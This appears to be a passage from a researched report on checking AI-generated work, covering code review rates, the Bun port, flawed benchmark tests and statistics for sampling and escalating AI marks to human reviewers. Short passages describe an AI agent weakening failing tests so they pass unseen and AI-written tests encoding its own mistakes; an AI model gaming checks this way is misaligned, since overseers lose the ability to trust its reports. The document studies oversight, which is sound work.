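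These figures probably understate how much people checked. O'Brien and colleagues counted only what each account explicitly mentioned, so someone who described looking at a plot did not also count as having run the code. Many of the tasks were small, such as rearranging a table of data, and may not have needed formal tests. But 28.7% of the same people said their programming in general regularly included unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. Either they tested AI-written code less often than other code, or many left the tests out of their accounts.

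The researchers' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the AI and their own ability to do the task. A supervisor should therefore ask what the researcher compared the results with, because asking "are you sure this works?" will reveal little.

de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, surveyed 119 software practitioners about language models. Most described depending on the models in a practical sense, because the models had become part of their routine and saved time. Some turned to a model before documentation or colleagues, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign of overreliance, although these people said they still verified the output.

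That interpretation is debatable, since the researchers define overreliance as trusting a system too much and skipping verification. But documentation and colleagues are independent sources that could contradict the model, so programmers who consult them less may be verifying with weaker evidence. The survey explored programmers' experiences and was not designed to estimate how common overreliance is, nor could it show how many errors their verification caught.

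### What merge and revert rates can show

Programmers in companies usually propose changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before someone merges them into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

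The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. AI was probably not the only cause. When He and colleagues compared developers with others in the same months, they attributed an increase of about 1.46-fold to AI use.

Human review became less common and less detailed over the same period. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the merge rate barely changed, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

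Like the acceptance rate in the FeedbackWriter trial, a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because reviewers could maintain it by approving changes without reading them. What happens after merging is more informative, according to He and colleagues.

Reverts are better evidence, but a defect leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than write a fix. If 2% of merged changes contain a serious defect, and developers notice and revert half of those changes, the revert rate is 1%. If defects doubled to 4% of changes but developers noticed and reverted only a quarter of them, the revert rate would still be 1%, while the share of changes with an undiscovered defect would have tripled from 1% to 3%.

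He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes that developers submitted within two weeks of merging AI-written code. Bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow the AI-written code. The comparison is rough because the researchers could not see whether a fix touched the same files. Two weeks is also too short to reveal a fault that appears only in the year-end accounts. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company would need experts to closely examine a random sample of merged changes to estimate how many defects got through.

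Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether AI-written code gets less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with who submits the code than with AI. Data from He et al. fit this explanation. For the same author in the same month, pull requests with the company's AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review.

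*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests in open-source projects by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code. Both findings can be true, because an analysis of review conversations leaves out the changes that nobody reviewed. None of these studies measures the catch rate, which is the share of faulty changes that reviewers reject or correct.

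### The Bun port

Sometimes there is too much AI-written code for anyone to read. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of the language model Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a widely used program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines and that the translation took 11 days and added more than a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,500 hours to read a million lines.

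Tests did most of the checking instead. Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions, which are statements that must be true when the program runs. The suite was written in TypeScript, not Zig, so it could also run on the new version. Sumner kept the new code as close as possible to the old, file by file, and treated any difference in behaviour as an error. The test suite and the old program provided reference answers, which most new software lacks.

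The Rust compiler and AI reviewers also checked the code. The compiler, which turns the code into a program that can run, rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. The reviewers then looked for errors that the compiler had accepted. At least two other model instances reviewed the code from each instance that wrote it. They were given only the changes and instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code compiled but could have crashed, because it released memory that another part of the program was still going to use. The reviewers were instances of the same model as the writer, so their check was not independent.

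Sumner himself mostly reviewed the process. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, read the resulting guide, and tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. He then read samples of the output, and when he found a problem, he changed the instructions that had produced it rather than correcting the code by hand. This is a sensible use of a person's time, because one faulty rule could put the same error in hundreds of files.

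By July, Willison (2026) had found traces of the Rust version inside his own copy of Claude Code. This shows the new version was in real use, but not how many errors remained in it. The account of how the port worked comes from Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

The port is also an unusually favourable case. A team that asks an AI for a new payroll system has no older version to copy and may have only a few hundred tests. Even for Bun, the tests could miss behaviour that users rely on but nobody thought to test. A faithful translation also keeps the old program's logic errors, and tests that missed them before still won't catch them.

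### When the tests are wrong

Tests are only as reliable as the expected results written into them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, which AI companies used to compare their models. The model is given a description of a fault to repair, and automated tests hidden from it check whether the repair works. Three experts reviewed each problem before it was added to the set.

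OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4%), despite the earlier expert review.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details that did not matter. One set of tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a programmer who fixed the fault but called the function something else would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that were not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came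 from a change that fixed three.

OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500, and there may be others among those it did not audit. This selection was likely to include tests that wrongly reject good code, because they make models fail, and to leave out most tests that wrongly accept bad code, because they let models pass. Tests that accept bad code are the greater danger for someone deciding whether to rely on AI-written code, and the audit provides little evidence of how common they are.

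The audit also found that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 could reproduce the exact fix for one problem from a short hint. It solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible from the description alone. A high score may therefore overstate how well a model would handle unfamiliar code.

OpenAI recommended another set of problems, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited that set too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. Writing tests that accept every correct program and reject every faulty one is evidently difficult even for well-resourced specialists.

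AI often writes the tests along with the code. If it misunderstood the request, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding, so the faulty code can pass. For example, an AI could run its faulty spring simulation, record the final position and write a test that expects that number. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that tests can also pass without exercising the behaviour that matters. She describes an evaluation in which one model submitted work in every trial, but an outside check accepted only 44% of it.

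People should therefore decide what the tests require, and read them as carefully as the code. In practice, tests may get less attention. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at pull requests by AI agents. In projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of the agents' changes to tests got no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Most projects rarely skipped review, but when one does, an agent could make a failing test pass by weakening it, without anyone seeing the change.

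### Working code and rejected research

Code can run correctly and still fail to answer the question it was written to answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

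The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. When one result seemed to overturn an agent's main finding, the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the project on tables, the agent tried six statistics of its own design, found that they gave no advantage, and concluded that no useful signal of that kind existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". In the other paper, the personality traits the agent tested appeared hand-picked. A reviewer could read all the code, rerun it and get identical numbers without discovering either problem, because both lay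 in the choice of experiments and the agents' conclusions.

AI reviewers noticed many of the same weaknesses as the human experts, but listed them alongside minor ones. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats, when they needed to redesign the experiments. The human experts contributed mainly by recognising which faults were fatal. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, but neither paper was good, so we can't tell whether it would have recognised a good one.

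Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail this way. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software around it, and saw nearly all the same failures.

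## Choosing which outputs people review

The experts who rejected the two AI-written papers read them closely, but an organisation whose system produces thousands of outputs a day cannot give each one that much attention, so it has to choose which ones people review. Some methods of choosing use escalation, which means sending an output to a person because a rule has marked it as doubtful. Every method leaves some errors that no reviewer will see.

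| Method | What people review | Errors that never reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | Every output | Things the AI should have produced but left out |
| Random sampling | A share of outputs, chosen by chance | Most errors, if the sample is small |
| Sampling by stakes | Outputs whose errors would do the most harm | Errors in outputs that seem minor |
| Escalation by low confidence | Outputs that the model gives a low confidence score | Confident errors |
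| Escalation by disagreement | Outputs on which several models, or several runs of one model, differ | Errors that all the models or runs share |
| Escalation by unusual input | Outputs for inputs unlike those in earlier tests | Errors on ordinary-looking inputs |

### Full review, random samples and stakes

Reviewing every output does not show people what the AI missed. Suppose an AI tool searches a building's drawings for places where pipes run into beams, and lists 40. An engineer who checks all 40 can remove the false ones but will not find any clashes the tool left out.

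Random sampling is useful for measuring errors, because every wrong mark has the same chance of being in the sample, but it corrects few of them. If 100 of 10,000 marks are wrong and examiners review 500 at random, they will see about five of the wrong ones.

Engineers often choose what to review by how serious a failure would be, as in IStructE's spot checks on elements whose failure could endanger life. Reviewers can then miss an error in a part that someone wrongly classed as minor. In marking, examiners can miss the largest errors if they review only marks near a grade boundary, which is the obvious choice. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and examiners review every AI mark from 47 to 53. They will check the mark of a student who deserved 48 and got 51, but not that of a student who deserved 40 and got 60.

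### How large a random sample has to be

Suppose a share *p* of all outputs is wrong. A randomly chosen output is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one wrong output in the sample, this has to fall to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If 1% of outputs are wrong, *n* is 298.1, so the sample needs 299 outputs.

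This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer catches only a share *d* of them, the probability of finding an error in a randomly chosen output is *pd*, which replaces *p* in the formula. The table uses a *d* of 44%, and the next section covers the source of that figure.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Sample if the reviewer catches every error | Sample if the reviewer catches 44% |
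|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 680 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,807 |

The formula also shows what a clean sample proves. If reviewers find no errors in *n* outputs, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

*p* = (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) / *d*

If reviewers check 300 outputs and find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, assuming they catch every error. The bound rises to about 2.3% if they catch only 44% of errors. An exam board that ignored the catch rate would report a bound less than half as high as its reviews support.

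Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that the error rate is low. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a paper from medicine, two reviewers confirmed 35 of the 40 outputs with the lowest confidence and all 24 outputs randomly selected from the rest. The researchers took this as a sign that the whole set was about as accurate as careful manual work. But even if the reviewers made no mistakes, finding no errors in 24 outputs rules out only error rates above about 12%.

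The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **Independent draws.** Thirty answers from each of ten students are not 300 independent draws, because one student's unusual handwriting could cause many of the errors. The formula also assumes a large pool of outputs. In a batch of only 1,000 with ten errors, a sample of 258 is enough for a perfect reviewer.
- **No false alarms.** A reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs will reject about 15 in a sample of 300 even if the AI made no errors. A second expert would have to confirm each rejection before anyone counted it.
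- **The same catch rate for every error.** If reviewers easily spot wrong units but never notice a wrong assumption, an average of 44% says little about how many wrong assumptions remain.

### Does a model's stated confidence predict its errors?

In escalation by confidence, the AI scores how sure it is of each output, and people review the outputs with low scores. The method is attractive because it takes little effort. It works if wrong outputs get lower scores than correct ones, even if the scores are not accurate as probabilities. For example, a model that reports 95% confidence when it is right and 90% when it is wrong is badly overconfident in its errors, but people who reviewed every output scored below 93% would see all of the wrong outputs and none of the correct ones.

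Recent general studies disagree about whether a model's confidence indicates that its answer is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy, although overconfidence grew as tasks became harder. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that confidence was largely independent of whether the answer was right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model did not have the best-calibrated confidence, and that several scored worse than a simple random baseline. An organisation therefore has to test its own model's confidence scores on its own task before using them to choose which outputs people review.

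In marking, a model's confidence scores often give only a little information about which marks are right. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested seven openly available models on science answers. The best model had an average AUC of 0.668, which means a correct mark had a higher confidence score than a wrong one only about two times in three. Because 86% of the scores were above 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 would have sent almost no marks to a person for review. A school that wanted at least 95% of its automated marks to be right could have automated only 11% to 20% of its marking, even with the best runs.

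Combining several signals works better. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) started with the confidence the model stated, the probability it assigned to its verdict, and how often repeated runs gave the same verdict. They added a measure of how ambiguous each answer was, which they got by grouping similar answers and checking whether people had given the answers in each group the same mark. A group that people had marked half right and half wrong counted as highly ambiguous.

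The model marked 70.4% of all answers correctly. After the researchers set aside the 40% with the lowest combined confidence, it was right on about 90% of the rest. Human markers would therefore have seen about 80% of the errors by reading 40% of the answers. The method first needs people to mark some answers, about 450 in this case. The researchers tested it with only one model on one set of questions.

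A newer model did better in a demanding exam, but most of its large errors would still have escaped review. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 mark 520 handwritten submissions from India's Physics Olympiad programme and a university course. In the theory papers of the final Olympiad camp, the AI's marks differed from the official ones by an average of 5.3% of the available marks where its confidence was high, and by 27.1% elsewhere.

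The researchers then calculated what would happen if examiners accepted every mark that had high confidence and no review flag. In the camp's theory and experimental papers, they would have accepted 1,724 of 1,898 question parts, including 87 where the mark was more than one point away from the official one. The researchers' rounded figures imply that about 150 parts in total were that far off. The rule would therefore have sent 9% of the parts to examiners and caught roughly 40% of the large differences, which is far better than chance but still misses most of them. Pathak and colleagues conclude that confidence can help examiners decide what to inspect first, but cannot replace their judgement on the final mark.

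There is less evidence from engineering, and it comes from test questions rather than real designs. In *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rated its confidence at an average of 4.64 out of 5 for correct answers and 4.15 for wrong ones, but it gave most of its answers the top score. A second model, GLM-4-32B, overestimated its accuracy at most confidence levels.

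Some exam researchers use the AI's mark itself to decide what a person reviews. Under the rule in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025), a person reviews every AI mark below a threshold, because earlier studies found that AI markers were more likely to reject correct work than to accept wrong work. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same filter. The filter misses overgenerous marks above the threshold, though the calculus study adds a separate risk screen for those. A board should find out whether its own AI marker tends to be too harsh or too generous before it adopts such a rule. In the first round of the Olympiad project, GPT-5.5 was too generous on average in every assessment, so a rule that escalated only low marks would have targeted the wrong kind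 of error.

### Escalation by disagreement in physics marking

If several models mark each answer, a board can have people review the answers on which the models differ most. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested this on four kinds of work in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. They used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1, but only three of these could read the scientific plots and mark them. The researchers averaged the models' marks to get a committee mark, then examined how its distance from the human mark related to the spread of the models' marks. The models marked the questions without seeing solutions, but for the plots they had the same 0-to-5 scoring guidance as the human markers.

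| Task | Number marked | Correlation between AI and human rankings | Correlation between disagreement and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and textbook questions | 1,151 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| University exam questions | 771 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Scientific plots | 1,400 | 0.84 to 0.91, depending on the model | 0.13 |
| Short essays | 55 scripts of five essays | 0.09 | −0.28 |

Escalation worked well for the school and textbook questions. The 20% of answers with the most disagreement contained 59% of the committee's total error, and the top 5% contained 19%. If people marked that 20%, the average error on the remaining answers would be 6.5% of the available marks, compared with 12.7% across all answers. For the plots, escalation did no better than reviewing a random sample, and for the essays it did worse.

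This is because a disagreement between models means something different in each task. Most of the school and textbook questions were worth one or two marks and had a single target answer. If one model marks an answer of 9.4 yards correct and another marks it wrong, at least one of them has made a mistake.

Averaging the models' marks strengthens the effect. If three of the five models award the only available mark, the committee mark is 0.6. The human mark can only be 0 or 1, so the committee is wrong by at least 0.4. If a board used the majority verdict instead, many of these split decisions would produce correct marks, and escalation might appear less beneficial.

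On a university question worth five marks, models can disagree and the committee's average mark can still be right. They might award 3, 4 and 5 for the same derivation because they weight its steps differently, and the examiner may also have given the average of 4. Only one examiner marked each of these questions, and inconsistencies in that examiner's marking would also weaken the correlation.

The plots show that even when marking is reliable, disagreement between models may not help people find errors. Human markers agreed well with one another on the plots, and so did the models, but the committee's remaining errors were small differences on a scale from 0 to 5. If every model gives 4 to a plot that people gave 5, there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

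Human markers barely agreed on the essays. The average correlation between two markers was only 0.05, so a committee mark could be far from the human average without being worse than any one person's mark. When the models also received example essays with their marks, the committee's marks moved closer to the human average, and its average error fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2, but it still could not rank the essays better than chance. For holistic work like this, Yeadon and colleagues recommend that people mark everything or moderate the results afterwards.

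Even on the school and textbook questions, all five models sometimes made the same mistake. All five gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero, and zero to nine that people had given full marks. These 22 answers account for about 15% of the committee's total error, but people who first review the answers the models disagree on most would reach them last. For example, every model accepted an answer about the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool that was almost seven times too small because it counted the water but not the air above it.

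A faulty mark scheme can cause such errors. When the researchers supplied false solutions, for example with the correct value multiplied by ten, the committee's average error on these questions rose to 31.6% of the available marks. Five fully correct answers, each worth several marks, received zero from all five models.

The study supports escalation by disagreement for questions with one target answer, but the exact savings may not carry over to a real exam. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers to the school, textbook and university questions, and students may make different mistakes. The researchers also assumed that people mark every escalated answer correctly when they calculated the savings.

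### Repeated runs and other comparisons

Running one model several times takes less effort than setting up five, but it reveals less, because a model that misunderstands a question tends to misunderstand it every time. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues ran each of their models five times, and 89.5% of the votes were unanimous. The majority verdicts were wrong in roughly 22% to 31% of cases, depending on the questions and the size of the model. Even if every split vote had produced a wrong verdict, more than half of the wrong verdicts would still have come from unanimous votes.

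Sapkota and Murshed propose having an AI compare random groups of students' marked answers and flag for review those that earned different marks for similar reasoning. This could reveal inconsistent marking, but not a mistake that the AI made for every student. Their study tested the marks but not this method of choosing answers for review.

In software, a comparison can fail because the second model lacks the information it needs. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) compared an AI judge with rule-based checks on 60 responses from a marketing assistant. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.13. The rules caught responses that arrived too late or came from the wrong part of the system, which the judge could not detect from the text it was given. The judge found poor content that the rules had missed. Such a system needs both checks, which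 often disagree only because they test for different faults.

### Escalation by unusual input

The range check for surrogate models in engineering is an example of escalation by unusual input, since it sends designs unlike the training data to the full simulation. Nobody outside the supplier of a language model can make that comparison, because they don't have access to the training data. A board can only compare new scripts with those in its own validation sample.

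Which answers get flagged depends on the features the board measures. A rule based on length and vocabulary will flag a two-line answer or one written partly in French, but not an essay of normal length that answers a different question in familiar words. It would probably also miss the swimming pool answer, which had suitable units and a plausible number. Such a rule is best for finding work outside the conditions in which the AI marker was tested, and it should not be the only way of choosing work for human review.

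### Sampling the outputs that no rule flags

People who review only flagged outputs can learn how many flags were justified, but not how many errors went unflagged. Suppose a rule flags 1,000 of 10,000 marks, and examiners find 300 errors among them. If the examiners also review a random 300 of the 9,000 unflagged marks and find six errors, or 2%, they can estimate that the unflagged marks contain about 180 errors. The rule would then have caught 300 of about 480 errors, or 63%.

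The examiners needed the random sample to estimate the rule's true share, but six errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 82%.

To get the overall error rate, they have to weight each group by its size:

Overall error rate = (share flagged × error rate in flagged group) + (share unflagged × error rate in unflagged group)

This gives 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 4.8%. Pooling the reviews would instead give 306 errors in 1,300 marks, or 23.5%, because the examiners deliberately looked where errors were common.

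*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) extends the same formula to several bands of confidence. The formula works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, as long as people review a random sample from every band. In simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to test questions, 200 reviews split equally between the bands gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. Splitting them in proportion to the size of each band reduced this to 2.5 points, because it put most of the reviews in the high-confidence bands, where most of the answers were.

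Much of the uncertainty in an estimated error rate can come from outputs that nothing has called into question. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) audits 508 reference queries, the database queries that serve as correct answers when people test AI-written code. Experts checked all 73 queries that earlier tests had flagged as suspect, 40 of the 130 that those tests had examined but not flagged, and 40 of the 305 that nothing had called into question. They estimated that 17.5% of all the queries were defective, with a range of 12.2% to 22.8%. Three quarters of the variance in that estimate came from the group of 305, so extra checks would have been most useful there.

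A pilot audit can help reviewers decide which outputs to check with their remaining reviews. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), people checked 350 LinkedIn records that an AI had classified. The AI had missed 62 cases and wrongly labelled eight, and the misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the resulting bias. The paper's procedure therefore assigns the next round of checks to records without the label. When a pilot does not clearly show which kind of error matters more, the procedure divides the checks between records with and without the label.

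If a second AI checks the unflagged outputs, people still have to measure how often that AI is wrong. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of models, with one judging the other's answers. Even under favourable assumptions, correcting for the judge's errors would have required fewer human checks than a plain random sample in only six pairs. No pair achieved this on harder questions with images, where GPT-5.5 accepted about 40% of the wrong answers it judged.

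## How often reviewers miss errors

Few researchers in education have measured how often reviewers recognise wrong outputs, and there is even less evidence from engineering. The experiments so far suggest that reviewers miss many errors, including some that should be easy to find, and that they also reject many correct outputs.

### A wrong mark from an AI or a colleague

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested 1,339 teachers in Greece. They put their plan for the experiment on a public register in advance.

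Each teacher saw one student's exercise in their own subject, with five answers and a list showing which were correct. The exercise came with a mark of 5 out of 10, and the teacher had to enter the mark it deserved. About half of the teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, while the others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers chose at random which teachers to tell that the 5 came from an AI grading system and which to tell that it came from a colleague.

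The main result is the average distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark:

Gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who gave the fair mark had a gap of 0.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
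| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% larger gap for the AI, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by the gap for a colleague. The adjustment accounts for differences between the teachers, such as age, subject and county. Without it, the difference between the two averages is 0.20, or about 14%.

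When the mark was too generous, the label had no detectable effect, but it may still matter because the confidence interval includes effects as large as the one for harsh marks, in either direction. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is too broad because the extra deference appeared only with harsh marks. When the researchers later asked the teachers how willing they were to let AI grade, the average answer was slightly negative.

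The evidence is weak for Goulas and colleagues' view that teachers accept a harsh AI mark because harshness makes the AI seem competent and accountable. Teachers rated the grader only after they had entered their own mark, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the mark was harsh. The difference between harsh and generous errors may also not hold elsewhere. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, lay participants in a simulated medical task were about equally willing to follow an AI whether it raised false alarms or missed cases.

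### Anchoring without AI

The teachers who thought the harsh mark came from a colleague ended up 1.38 marks from the fair mark on average, which is 46% of the original three-mark error. The AI label raised this to 53%. If anchoring explains the gaps, most of the effect came from seeing any mark, and the AI label added a little. Teachers corrected generous marks less well under either label, leaving 60% to 64% of the error.

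The experiment cannot show how much of this was anchoring, because every teacher saw a suggested mark. Some might have given the better exercise a 7 anyway, or been reluctant to give anyone a 2. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), a further registered experiment, includes a group with no suggested mark, as well as both correct and incorrect suggestions, but the register has no results. *Teacher Biases and AI*, another registered experiment, uses real student scripts, and a third of the teachers mark without AI.

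The average gap doesn't show what share of teachers caught the error. An average of 1.5 could mean that half of the teachers gave the fair mark and half left the 5 unchanged, or that all of them gave 6.5. Because every suggested mark was wrong, the experiment also doesn't measure how often teachers reject correct ones.

The survey took a median of 7.2 minutes, covered one exercise per teacher and affected no real student. Teachers could easily work out the fair mark from the list of correct answers, so a lack of information can't explain why so much of the error remained. In ordinary marking, teachers have to judge the answers themselves, which makes errors harder to find, but they may take more care over their own students. Goulas and colleagues accept that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could lead teachers either to rely more on AI or to judge more independently.

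### Planted errors in ratings of teaching videos

The 44% catch rate used earlier to calculate sample sizes comes from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026). EduPanel is an AI system that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, reviewed its ratings of 12 videos on ten qualities each.

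The experts first watched the videos and gave their own ratings without seeing the AI's. They then saw the AI's rating and its reasons, recorded how far they agreed on a scale from 1 to 5, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's ratings with planted errors, which are known mistakes put among real outputs to measure or train reviewers. Each planted rating was at least two points from the AI's original rating. The experts were told to verify the AI's ratings and not copy them, but they did not know about the planted errors.

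The analysis covers 26 planted errors, and counts one as caught if the expert's agreement was 1 or 2. On that measure:

- experts caught 44% of the planted errors, and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct ratings;
- they caught 29% of errors of two points, 41% of errors of three points and 55% of errors of four points;
- they caught 51% of ratings that were too high and 40% of those that were too low.

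The experts missed 45% of four-point errors, even though these are the largest possible on this scale and turn the worst rating into the best or the reverse.

It is unclear whether reviewers generally catch generous or harsh errors more easily. Dong and colleagues' experts did better with ratings that were too high, but the Greek teachers left larger gaps when the mark was too generous. The teaching assistants in the FeedbackWriter trial also found it harder to notice when the AI was too lenient. The difference in EduPanel is based on only nine planted errors that were too high and 17 that were too low.

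The experts revised their own ratings only 21% of the time after seeing a planted error and 17% of the time after seeing a correct AI rating. Dong and colleagues conclude that people can recognise a bad output without acting on it. But an expert who had given a video 4, disagreed with the AI's planted 1 and kept the 4 was right to do so. Failing to act on a disagreement is dangerous when the AI's mark stands until somebody changes it, as it does when a teacher approves AI drafts.

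The 44% catch rate may overstate or understate how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary review. The experts formed their own view before seeing the AI's, and the researchers kept only errors that people could verify from the video. Both choices probably made the errors easier to catch. But the experts' own ratings agreed only moderately with one another, so some of the missed errors may be differences of opinion. A single researcher also decided the reference ratings after reading the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues instead used the experts' blind ratings as the reference, the experts separated planted errors from correct ratings about as well.

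Reviewers miss some errors because they lack the necessary knowledge. One of the videos, about how cells divide to form eggs and sperm, said that DNA is copied during the first phase of division, but it is copied before division begins. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct in their blind ratings, and one commented on not knowing enough to judge it. The AI detected the mistake, but if it had not, these reviewers would probably not have corrected it.

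### What these rates mean for 1,000 outputs

An earlier example had 1,000 AI outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer who caught 80% of the errors. The table replaces that 80% with EduPanel's catch rate of 44% and keeps the false-alarm rate at 10%.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 28 | 22 | 50 |
| Correct outputs | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Total | 883 | 117 | 1,000 |

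The reviewer catches 22 errors and lets 28 through, so about 3.2% of the outputs that pass contain errors, compared with 1.2% in the earlier example. The reviewer also rejects 95 correct outputs, more than four for every error caught. If all 50 errors were as small as the two-point ones in EduPanel, the reviewer would catch only about 15.

If the reviewer replaces each of the 117 rejected outputs with their own answer, they may introduce errors into some of the 95 that were correct. *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* describes this risk in medical education, where teachers and an AI classified exam questions by the kind of thinking they require. When the teachers disagreed with the AI, they were right only 29.4% of the time.

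These rates come from opinions about teaching videos, so they may not apply to engineering reviews. The nearest engineering evidence is in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), in which AI agents ran X-ray experiments with a person on the team. In three experiments, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the logged errors that one group of agents introduced. These percentages don't measure how likely the person was to catch an error, because the log contains only errors that the person or an agent found, and other agents may have found many of them first. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person could check whether the results made physical sense.

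### Tutors and lay participants

An experiment with tutors helps separate errors people miss because the task is hard from errors they miss because the AI misled them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay participants to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise names what the student did well and credits their effort, unlike "good job".

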